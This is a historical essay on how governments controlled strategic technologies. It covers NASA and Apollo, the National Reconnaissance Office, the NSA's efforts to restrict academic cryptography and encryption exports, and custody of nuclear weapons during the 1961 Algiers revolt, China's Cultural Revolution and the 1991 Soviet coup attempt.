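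The rules on information reversed the presumption of secrecy behind Restricted Data. NASA had to make what it learned available to the public unless a law or a security classification prevented it, and nothing in the Act allowed the administrator to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Inventions that contractors' employees made during NASA work generally became the property of the United States, unless the administrator waived the government's rights.

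The Act also set up a committee to keep NASA and the Defense Department informed of each other's work. The committee soon failed. In 1959 the Air Force developed a new upper stage for its rockets without telling NASA, which was paying for a similar one. By the time NASA found out and cancelled its own, the duplication had cost $16 million.

### How the Army lost its rocket engineers

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with about 8,000 employees, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Nearly all came from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, and they had little experience of building satellites or large rockets. Keith Glennan, the first administrator, therefore told Army Secretary Wilber Brucker that NASA intended to take 2,100 scientists from the Redstone missile team, along with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Time reported that Brucker protested to the deputy defence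 secretary, while Redstone's commander, General John Medaris, flew to Washington to fight the plan. They won a delay, and that December the Army gave up the laboratory but kept the missile team, including Wernher von Braun.

The Army could not keep von Braun for long, because it had no use for his next rocket, Saturn. The Air Force was responsible for the longest-range missiles, and Saturn was bigger than any existing weapon required. The 1959 *Memorandum From Gates and Glennan to Eisenhower* stated that there was "no clear military requirement" for such boosters but a definite need for them in civilian exploration. It recommended moving Saturn and von Braun's division to NASA, which happened in stages by July 1960. Unlike the SS at Peenemünde, NASA relied on a public law and a presidential decision for the transfer, and agreed to help preserve the group's leadership.

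The Air Force was a more serious rival. In April 1960 its chief of staff, General Thomas White, wrote to his staff, telling them to cooperate with NASA, which he expected to be "closely associated, if not eventually combined with the military". The letter leaked to Overton Brooks, chairman of the House space committee, who held hearings on whether the Air Force was planning to take over NASA. White denied it. President John F. Kennedy then assured Brooks in writing that he had no intention of subordinating NASA to the Defense Department.

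The department tried again anyway in late 1962, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara surprised NASA's leaders by proposing to merge their Gemini programme with an Air Force office and run both from the Pentagon. Gemini was to practise the manoeuvres needed for a Moon flight, and James Webb, Glennan's successor, replied that it was vital to the lunar landing. McNamara settled for a joint planning board that changed very little. A year later he cancelled the Air Force's own piloted spaceplane, having never received a convincing explanation of its purpose.

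### Directing Apollo

Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit. Webb and McNamara had just sent him a memorandum that called space projects "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war" and accepted national prestige as a reason for them, an argument Eisenhower had rejected.

Kennedy had little interest in space beyond the Moon landing. At a White House meeting in November 1962, which he secretly recorded, he told NASA administrator James Webb that the landing had to be the agency's top priority because he was "not that interested in space". Webb, a lawyer who had been Truman's budget director, openly disagreed and argued for a broad American lead in space science and technology, but Kennedy kept him in the job.

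Webb also had to ask Congress for money every year, and Congress used this to influence policy as well as spending. It cut roughly $600 million from Kennedy's request for the 1964 fiscal year. After Kennedy suggested a joint lunar expedition with the Soviet Union, Congress barred NASA from spending that year's money on one without congressional consent. Local interests also mattered. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's appropriations, represented Houston, where NASA built its new centre for human spaceflight.

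George Mueller, a civilian engineer from the missile industry, ran human spaceflight under Webb from September 1963. He doubted that Apollo would meet Kennedy's deadline, and asked the Air Force for Brigadier General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the Minuteman missile. Phillips became director of the Apollo programme in October 1964 and brought dozens of other officers with him. He introduced the Air Force's method of controlling design changes. Once NASA had fixed a design, an engineer who wanted to alter a part had to show a board how the change would affect the cost, the schedule and any other part it touched. Phillips remained a serving officer, but on Apollo he answered to Mueller and Webb.

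Mueller was also willing to overrule von Braun. The Huntsville engineers liked to add a live stage to a rocket only after the stages below it had flown successfully. Mueller calculated that this would take too many flights and ordered them to launch the complete Saturn V on its first test. They thought this was reckless but went along, and the test succeeded in November 1967.

Between 80 and 90 per cent of NASA's budget went to contractors, such as North American Aviation, which built the main spacecraft, and Grumman, which built the lunar lander. NASA still needed people who could tell whether the contractors were doing good work. Day notes that NASA had inherited both the Army's habit of developing hardware in its own laboratories and the Air Force's reliance on industry. The engineers who came from the Army probably made NASA a better judge of its contractors than a purely administrative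 agency would have been.

In 1965 about 34,000 people worked for NASA and 377,000 for its contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), by Deborah Stine, puts Apollo's total cost at $19.4 billion, with a peak of $3.0 billion in the 1966 fiscal year. Including contractors, NASA's workforce was more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, and Apollo cost over four times as much after inflation. However, Stine finds that each programme took 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year.

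### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a spacecraft on the launch pad when a fire broke out in the cabin. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure from the fire held it shut. All three died within minutes.

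Webb persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to let NASA investigate the fire itself. Most members of the review board worked for the agency, which was a good reason for suspicion, but the board's April report was severe. The board could not identify the exact source of the fire, though it suspected an electrical fault. It blamed NASA and North American for the flammable materials, poor wiring and lack of a quick way out, and found that nobody had classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

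Committees of both houses held hearings, and in February Senator Walter Mondale asked about a critical review of North American that NASA had not mentioned. Phillips had taken a team to the company in late 1965 and found its work late, over budget and badly managed. He had written to the company's president that he saw little basis for confidence in its future performance. NASA's witnesses answered Mondale evasively. Word of the review had apparently never reached Webb, the administrator. When he learned of it, he resisted giving Congress the full document, arguing that contractors would be less frank with NASA if such reviews became public. A congressman eventually obtained a copy and released it.

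The Senate committee concluded in 1968 that the problems Phillips had described did not cause the fire, but it criticised NASA for failing to tell Congress about them. Mondale also accused the agency of evasiveness and a patronising attitude. NASA had no legal authority to keep the review from the committees, but they could hardly demand a document they did not know about. Mondale had reportedly heard of it from a journalist. If the programme had been secret, he would have been much less likely to hear of it, and the journalist would have risked prosecution.

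The hearings and the board's report led NASA to replace the manager of its spacecraft office and North American to replace the head of its space division. Engineers also removed most of the flammable material, mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch and designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. Congress created an independent safety panel to advise the agency. Astronauts did not fly an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

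### The National Reconnaissance Office

While NASA broadcast its launches, the government was hiding a second space programme. On 6 September 1961 the deputy defence secretary sent the director of the CIA a letter establishing the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to coordinate the spy satellites of the CIA and the Air Force. *Out of the Black* (Richelson 2008) reports that the office's existence was classified Secret and its programme's existence Top Secret. Until then the Air Force's satellite project had been fairly open, and that April the Pentagon's public telephone directory had listed the project's director. Kennedy and his advisers feared that the Soviet Union would feel obliged to attack spy satellites if the United States admitted to having them.

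The government did not officially acknowledge the office until 18 September 1992, although the *New York Times* had mentioned it briefly in 1971 and the *Washington Post* had described it in 1973, after a congressional report named it by mistake. A civilian Air Force official usually ran the office, but civilian leadership did not open it to public scrutiny. There could be no public hearing of the kind that followed the Apollo 1 fire, because even the office's name was secret.

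NASA had some involvement in this work. The National Security Archive's *Spies and Shuttles* (2015) describes how it provided cover stories for covert operations and helped to monitor Soviet missile tests. In May 1960, for example, NASA announced that a missing U-2 spy plane had been studying the weather. The NRO's *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program* reveals that the office also secretly helped NASA by giving it a camera system from a cancelled spy satellite, which NASA used to photograph the Moon. The two agencies also built hardware for a more powerful lunar camera in a project called UPWARD, which they cancelled in 1967. According to Day's *Strange bedfellows*, nothing about the project leaked for four decades.

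In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for an AI programme modelled on Apollo, which they praise as public and civilian-led. It was both, but the government could run Apollo in the open partly because it kept its most sensitive space work elsewhere.

### Congress cuts the budget

By the mid-1960s NASA had most of the things that might give a programme political power. It employed people in nearly every state, its astronauts were national heroes, and large companies depended on its contracts. But its appropriation fell from a peak of about $5.25 billion for fiscal year 1965 to about $4 billion for fiscal year 1969, which ended three weeks before the first Moon landing. By then its contractors employed about half as many people on NASA work as in 1965.

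The sharpest dispute came in the summer of 1967. The war in Vietnam was expensive, there were riots in American cities, and the fire had damaged NASA's reputation. Congress cut about $500 million from Johnson's request of $5.1 billion. It refused to pay for a robotic landing on Mars and reduced the money for Apollo Applications, NASA's plan for using its Moon rockets and spacecraft after the first landings. That August the Houston centre invited companies to study sending astronauts past Mars and Venus. Joseph Karth, a congressman who normally supported the agency, was furious and said that anyone who persisted with such plans would be stopped. Johnson did not fight the cuts. A year later Webb ordered production of the Saturn V to end after the fifteenth rocket, before any had carried a crew.

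Congress protected the landing itself, perhaps because abandoning Kennedy's promise so late would have been humiliating, but NASA's supporters could not turn that commitment into a permanent claim on the budget. Their failure is good evidence that fame and a large payroll were not enough for political capture, but a weaker guide to weapons programmes. No president needed a Moon rocket to defend the country, so NASA had little leverage over one who refused its requests.

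The success of Apollo did not secure NASA's later plans. In September 1969, two months after the first landing, a group led by the vice president offered Nixon several plans for the next decades, including a space station and an expedition to Mars. He approved none of them as a whole, and NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings in 1970. Von Braun, whose influence had worried Eisenhower, moved to NASA's headquarters that year to plan the agency's future. He could not get funding for his plans, and in 1972 he left to work for an aircraft company.

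## Cryptography: state secrecy and researchers outside government

The government could direct Apollo's engineers through jobs and contracts because they worked for NASA or its contractors. In the 1970s, a few American academics began publishing research on cryptography, the making of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, had regarded the subject as its own. It did not employ these researchers, so it needed another way to control them.

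### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

A related method lets two strangers agree on a secret number while someone listens. Suppose Anna and Ben openly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Anna privately picks 3, calculates $2^3 = 8$, and announces 8, the remainder after dividing by 11. Ben privately picks 4 and announces 5, the remainder of $2^4 = 16$. Anna then raises Ben's 5 to the power 3, Ben raises Anna's 8 to the power 4, and each divides the result by 11 and gets a remainder of 4. The listener has heard 2, 11, 8 and 5 but not the shared 4. He could find it by trial and error in this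 small example, but if the numbers were hundreds of digits long, the search was far beyond any computer of the time.

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, realised in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. According to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, his inspiration was a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories, in which the receiver of a call drowned out the message by adding noise to the line. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. When the American Whitfield Diffie asked Ellis at a meeting in 1982 how he had come to invent the technique, Ellis replied, "that is what you did," according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*.

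Secrecy therefore bound the British discoverers for more than twenty years, but it could not stop anyone else from having the same idea. Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, outlined the concept in June 1976 and published a working method that November. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the RSA system, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. It was essentially Cocks's scheme. (Diffie has accepted that the British got there independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.)

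Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman offered their RSA paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests. The NSA had reviewed and approved the research grant that Rivest used for this work. His proposal was so general that the agency's experts did not see what it might lead to.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was planning a symposium at Cornell University. He gave only his home address. He warned that federal arms export rules covered cryptography, so the institute and its authors might face prosecution for publishing. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

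Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented him from publishing. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was a greater risk, because a public talk might count as an export if the Act was read broadly. But a prosecution might well have failed under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Hellman recalled the lawyer saying that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him. That October, Hellman presented two graduate students' papers himself, because the university could protect a professor more easily than a student. The students stood beside him on the stage during the talk, and the government took no action in response.

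The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 was a more effective tool. It lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even one who has never held a security clearance. In 1978 the Patent Office used it against George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and against three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he disclosed his invention. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the Patent Office did not tell Davida why it had issued the order, how long it would last, or whether he could appeal.

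Two NSA directorates opposed the order on the scrambler, according to a declassified agency history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The device used techniques that were already public, but the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security". The inventors protested, newspapers took up both cases, and officials withdrew the orders within months.

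Bad publicity defeated those two orders, but the Act survived, and the same reader cites a figure of 5,915 secrecy orders in force in 2020. The Act works because anyone who wants a patent has to submit the invention to the government. Inventors have also seldom managed to test the Act in court. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* describes a rare case in which the government paid inventors $63,000, ending a lawsuit that could have threatened the law. A researcher who publishes without seeking a patent avoids the Act.

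### What the NSA feared

The NSA had serious reasons for wanting secrecy. Wallerstein lists three: foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in the codes it was already breaking, or learn how to attack American codes. Codes stay in use for a long time. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines to last until 2030. A single paper could therefore expose equipment that would take years to replace. The NSA could hardly prove its case in public, because naming a code it had broken would have prompted the code's owner to change it.

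Hellman argued that businesses were coming to depend on computers, and that weak commercial codes themselves threatened national security. Inman had assumed that only governments and drug dealers bought encryption, and he first understood the commercial need when he visited researchers in California. Decades later, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption had spread much more slowly than he expected and had done less damage than he feared. This suggests that he overestimated the danger, though later export controls may have helped slow the spread of encryption.

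Inman nevertheless had his lawyers draft a bill along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. It would have let a new board restrict sensitive work on cryptography for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress never seriously considered the bill. Both Congress and the Carter administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

### *United States v. Progressive*

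In 1979 a court had to decide whether the government could use the Atomic Energy Act to stop people who had never worked in the nuclear programme from publishing. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that the information was already public. In February its editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

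The judge, Robert Warren, granted an injunction on 26 March. The Act allowed courts to block illegal disclosures of Restricted Data in advance as well as punish them afterwards. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that some of the facts were public but found no correct description of the American design in print. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave evidence for the government. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He did not think it would enable anyone to build a bomb in a basement, since that took a large industry and skilled scientists.

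Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. The weakness of this reasoning is that it could justify suppressing almost anything connected with a large enough disaster, however unlikely that disaster is. But Warren also found that publication would speed up other countries' work.

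The injunction held for about six months. Other newspapers then published the information, the government abandoned the case, and the article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, think the government would almost certainly have lost. That is far from clear, since the one judge who decided the question agreed with the government. The more practical problem was that an injunction against one magazine did not stop others who could work out the same facts from publishing them.

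### Grants, standards and voluntary review

Without a new law, the NSA tried to control cryptography research through funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds basic research, that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security. The NSA suggested that it fund the work instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his research would be classified. The foundation funded him anyway, but required him to withhold for up to sixty days any results that might need to be classified, while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different wording for Rivest.

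Inman also helped create a study group under the American Council on Education, a universities' association. It had nine members, including the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency's advice could ignore it or appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

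By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. Researchers probably cooperated because the agency asked for so little. The NSA still worried that authors might publish a major breakthrough before it could object. The arrangement lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein doubted that a similar arrangement would work in other sciences, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and the NSA was unusually well qualified to judge their papers.

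The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s the government was adopting a cipher from IBM as its Data Encryption Standard. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The NSA wanted to cut the key in IBM's cipher from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard. Companies did not have to use the standard, but most preferred a cipher that worked with everyone else's equipment.

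### Export controls and the Clipper chip

The government couldn't stop researchers from publishing, but it could make encryption products hard to sell abroad. Export law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could buy something just as good elsewhere. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of separate versions, so it often sold weak encryption at home too. Diffie and Landau therefore think that export controls limited cryptography inside the United States, which Congress had never voted to do. Diffie was not a neutral observer, but the commercial reasoning is convincing.

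In 1992 the NSA agreed to make it easier to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Keys that short protected a company's plans poorly, but they could still hamper an agency that had to decide in a fraction of a second whether to record each message.

Free software was harder to control. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision had something to do with a book in which MIT Press had published the program's entire source code, in type that a computer could easily scan. The government never claimed that it could ban the book, so prosecutors would have had to argue that the same text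 became a munition when someone put it on a disk.

In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which offered a stronger cipher with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would hold separate parts of each chip's key, which officials could combine to decrypt messages. The government used its power to set federal standards, as it had for the earlier cipher, but this did not oblige private customers to buy the chip, and few did. Foreign companies had especially little reason to choose a device whose messages American officials could decrypt. In 1994 Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. That law was much easier to enforce because it applied to companies with fixed equipment and known addresses.

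Officials increasingly defended controls as a way to catch terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. The NSA and the FBI also argued, reasonably, that American companies' exports could spread strong encryption faster than anyone else's, because those companies now led the world in it (Government Executive, *Keys to the Code*, 1997). But in 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the panel as ignorant of the secret evidence.

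### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. Instead of applying for an export licence, he sued, arguing that the government could not require permission for speech. He won in a district court in 1996 and before three appeal judges in 1999. The appeal judges protected source code that people could read, but not code written only for a machine. The court then withdrew their opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the ruling is not a binding precedent.

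The government changed the rules mostly for other reasons. The internet had created a large demand for secure payments, and programmers around the world were sharing code that no single company controlled. In 1998 officials made it easier to export 56-bit products, but customers already wanted 128-bit ones. A bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees in 1999. That September Vice President Al Gore, who needed Silicon Valley's support in his presidential campaign, announced that the administration would loosen them itself.

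Under the US rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export most encryption products that were widely sold, with keys of any length, after a single review. People who posted free source code only had to notify the government. The government kept tighter controls on many sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting national communications networks, the NSA's main targets. In June the European Union announced that it was ending controls among its members and close partners, and the United States relaxed its rules again in July.

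By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Diffie and Landau offer one explanation. The government's proposals had come to focus on giving police access to particular suspects' messages under a court order. Such access was of little use to the NSA, which secretly collected foreign messages in bulk. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, and companies had little reason to make it if they couldn't export it.

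### When secrecy binds outsiders

Secrecy restricts outsiders most effectively when the state owns scarce materials that they need. Anyone who learned the design of a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article still needed fissionable material and large plants to build one, whereas anyone who sent off for the RSA paper could use its method on an ordinary computer.

Funding research also helps a state control it, provided that researchers cannot get money elsewhere. The National Science Foundation let Adleman keep his research out of the NSA's control, whereas the Office of Naval Research, a military funder, promised Inman that it would coordinate its grants with the agency. If all the money for cryptography research had come from the armed forces, Adleman would have had to accept their terms or change subjects.

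State control also requires that no rival abroad can publish or supply the same thing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team defeated Leo Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939 by publishing in *Nature*. Similarly, people outside the United States were widely using the Data Encryption Standard by the early 1990s, despite export limits. American controls had been most effective while American companies dominated the world market.

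Patent and export law gave the government some power even where these conditions were missing, because inventors and companies needed its permission to make money. It had much less power over people like Zimmermann and Bernstein, who were willing to give their programs away.

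## Nuclear programmes during coups and purges: Algeria, China and the Soviet Union

Soldiers might capture a nuclear weapon by force, unlike a mathematical method. A government that owns nuclear weapons has to trust the people who guard them, and a coup or a purge can leave those people unsure whom to obey. Sokolski and Tertrais collected studies of several such crises, with replies from other specialists. The crises include a revolt by French generals in Algeria in 1961, the Cultural Revolution in China, and the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991.

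### Algeria, April 1961

When Charles de Gaulle came to power in 1958, he inherited a war in Algeria, which was then part of France, and a nuclear programme close to its first test. By early 1961, about 480,000 French troops were in Algeria. Many officers had supported de Gaulle because they expected him to keep the territory, and they felt betrayed when he began to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. Few cared much about nuclear weapons. General Edmond Jouhaud, who helped lead the officers' revolt against him, had asked in 1958, "How is the atom bomb going to help us pacify Algeria?"

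France tested its bombs near Reggan, a small town in the Algerian Sahara. Colonel Celerier, who ran the base there, answered to a special weapons command in Paris for nuclear work and to the army's Sahara command for local defence. The Sahara command was still in Algiers, which also supplied the base. General Jean Thiry ran the tests and answered to both the defence ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the devices. In April 1961 his group had charge of France's fourth device, which used plutonium, and was preparing to explode it.

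Officials had first ordered the test for 24 April or later, then postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work. On the night of 21 April, Jouhaud and three other generals, Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan and André Zeller, rebelled, and by morning they held Algiers. De Gaulle met his prime minister at nine o'clock on 22 April, and by 11.30 officials in Paris were discussing an earlier test with the staff at Reggan. A formal order on 23 April set the test for the 24th or later.

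Challe also telephoned Thiry, a fellow air force general. As the physicist Yves Rocard remembered the call, Challe told Thiry not to detonate his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry answered vaguely and did not explode the device on the 24th.

Witnesses disagree about the reason for the delay. The forecast for that morning was poor, and the tests had to take place at dawn, so missing one morning meant waiting a full day. But the army's commander in the Sahara had joined the revolt and was pressing Thiry to hold back, and some soldiers at the base openly sympathised with the rebels. Pierre Billaud, an engineer with the Atomic Energy Commission, suspected that Thiry used the weather as an excuse while he waited to see who would win.

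Others at the base were more worried about losing the device. Celerier kept the armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. When the time came to move the device to its tower, about 50 kilometres away, a heavily guarded convoy set off with nothing on board, and an engineer drove the core there in a Citroën 2CV. (Another witness thought the engineers simply liked the car's soft suspension.)

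The four generals gave up at about two in the morning on 25 April, but nobody at Reggan knew. An hour later the staff there cut their links with Algiers so that the rebels could not announce the test first. The staff exploded the device at 6.05, despite blowing sand. It yielded roughly one kiloton, but its designers had expected between 6 and 18.

For decades, people said that French officials had destroyed a bomb to keep it from the rebels. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the story to a two-page 1968 article by Donald Brennan, who relied largely on one anonymous participant. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, concluded in 2008 that it had never happened, but later accepted part of it. His *When Armies Divide* describes Challe's call but says the rebels did not try to seize the device.

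Bruno Tertrais, who co-edited the book and wrote its chapter on Algeria, thinks both versions are too simple. He concludes that de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show the French public, the army and foreign governments that he was still in charge. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle said much the same in interviews in the 1990s. De Gaulle could also have ordered the device destroyed immediately if he had feared its capture, so he probably had other reasons for ordering the test. At Reggan, however, fear that the rebels would capture the device was one of Thiry's reasons for going ahead in bad weather.

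The evidence for de Gaulle's motive is not very strong. One of the three men was Pierre Messmer, the defence minister in 1961, who had told a seminar in 1992 that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test. Nautilus Institute's *France* also criticises most recent writing on French nuclear weapons because it comes from think-tank experts who depend on state and arms-industry money. Tertrais works for a Paris think tank and used information from the Atomic Energy Commission. But his account of a hesitant general and a failed test is unflattering to the officials involved.

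In a reply to the chapter, Gregory Giles argues that de Gaulle did in effect order the test as soon as possible. Giles also wonders whether Thiry delayed at all, since the device may not have been ready on the 24th.

The rebels could not have used the device as a weapon without redesigning it. Its explosives and core were in separate stores, and the final assembly relied on automatic machinery in the test tower. The rebels could still have announced that they had an atomic bomb, which would have embarrassed de Gaulle. His government already looked weak. Constantin Melnik, the prime minister's intelligence coordinator, told Jenkins that old tanks without ammunition were guarding government buildings in Paris.

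The revolt was over before the explosion, so the bomb did not save de Gaulle. The revolt failed because few units joined it and, according to Small Wars Journal, because the generals were divided and hesitant. Nuclear weapons later helped strengthen the French presidency. In 1962 de Gaulle proposed that voters elect the president directly, partly because he thought a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons needed a popular mandate.

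### China, 1966–67

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the committee that supervised the programme for the Communist Party. Under him, Marshal Nie Rongzhen headed the military science commission, which controlled the missile range in Gansu, the nuclear test site at Lop Nor in Xinjiang, and a unit called 22 Base that stored the warheads in Qinghai. The main weapons research centre, the 221 Factory, was also in Qinghai but belonged to a separate ministry. Zhou and Nie had considerable authority over the programme, but only as long as Mao Zedong supported them.

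In May 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, calling on young people to attack officials he accused of betraying socialism. Groups of these young people became known as Red Guards. By September the engineers at the 221 Factory had split into rival factions, one of them supporting the radicals.

On 27 October, missile crews fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated land from Gansu to western Xinjiang, where it exploded as planned. Nie later wrote that if the warhead had gone off early or fallen in the wrong place, the consequences "would be too ghastly to contemplate". He supervised the launch himself and described it as an assignment, so China's leaders had apparently chosen to take this risk. It is therefore doubtful that missile troops under radical influence acted without authorisation, although Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, says the launch looked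 that way to some people.

The factions became more dangerous in January 1967. Radicals from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, set out to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had them intercepted. Wang Enmao, Xinjiang's military commander and party leader, reportedly threatened to seize Lop Nor unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Stokes dates this threat to February 1967. In the book's introduction, Tertrais dates it to about December 1966 and says only that Wang is believed to have made it indirectly.

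If Wang made the threat, he used the nuclear programme to influence a decision outside it, which resembles political capture. But he was a regional leader trying to protect himself and was not part of the programme. Stokes does not report how Mao responded, and Wang lost his post in 1968.

The worst violence near the programme happened in Xining, the capital of Qinghai. Radicals, including some from the 221 Factory, had occupied the provincial newspaper's building. On 23 February soldiers retook it, killing 169 civilians and injuring 178. On 5 March Zhou, at Nie's urging, put Qinghai under martial law and sent the army to take control of the 221 Factory. Major General Jia Qianrui, who had chosen sites for China's warhead stores, led the five-member committee in charge. The programme recovered quickly enough to test its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June.

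Scientists depended on Zhou and Nie for protection, and the two men could send in troops because Mao still wanted the weapons. The protection was uneven. In June 1968 members of a rival faction in Beijing beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist important to the missile programme. Zhou ordered special protection for a list of leading specialists only after the killing. Soviet physicists had been somewhat safer in 1949 because Stalin could cancel a hostile conference whenever he liked, whereas nobody fully controlled the crowds Mao had encouraged.

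The turmoil may also have changed where China kept its warheads. By 1969 Jia was helping to move the central store from Qinghai to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi. Stokes suggests that the leadership wanted the warheads further from the unrest, but he also mentions fear of a Soviet attack. Surveyors had already listed the new site as a possible store in 1958. 22 Base remained separate from the missile force until 1979.

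In October 1969 the defence minister, Lin Biao, whom Mao had named as his successor, put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao. Mao was furious. Stokes speculates that he may have feared an attempt to take control of nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver writes in his reply that Stokes shows Mao interpreting the order that way, but Stokes says only that such a move might have disturbed Mao. Stokes's chapter contains no evidence that Lin tried to obtain warheads, or that Mao used them to defeat Lin. Mao relied mostly on the army and the party.

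### The Soviet Union, August 1991

In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons near Baku. According to an anonymous witness interviewed by Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet Union, bombers were about to fly the weapons out when a crowd blocked the runway. The commander ordered a crew member to fire the aircraft's cannon into the runway, moving the shots gradually towards the crowd until it scattered. Over the following year, the army withdrew its nuclear weapons from most of the smaller republics.

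By then three people had portable consoles for the launch system, often called nuclear briefcases: the president, Mikhail Gorbachev; the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov; and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Sokov says Gorbachev's console could authorise a launch once the warning system had registered an attack. The other two consoles could do so only if a preliminary order had put the system on heightened alert and the president's console had been out of contact for a long time.

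This arrangement protected the Soviet Union against an enemy who killed its leader, but it also gave conspirators an opportunity. On 18 August 1991 Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and other senior officials moved against Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea. They wanted to stop him signing a treaty that would have given more power to the republics. At 4.32 that afternoon the KGB cut off his communications, including his link to the launch system. The next day an officer took his console to the defence ministry, where it was no longer usable. Gorbachev was without a working console for about 73 hours.

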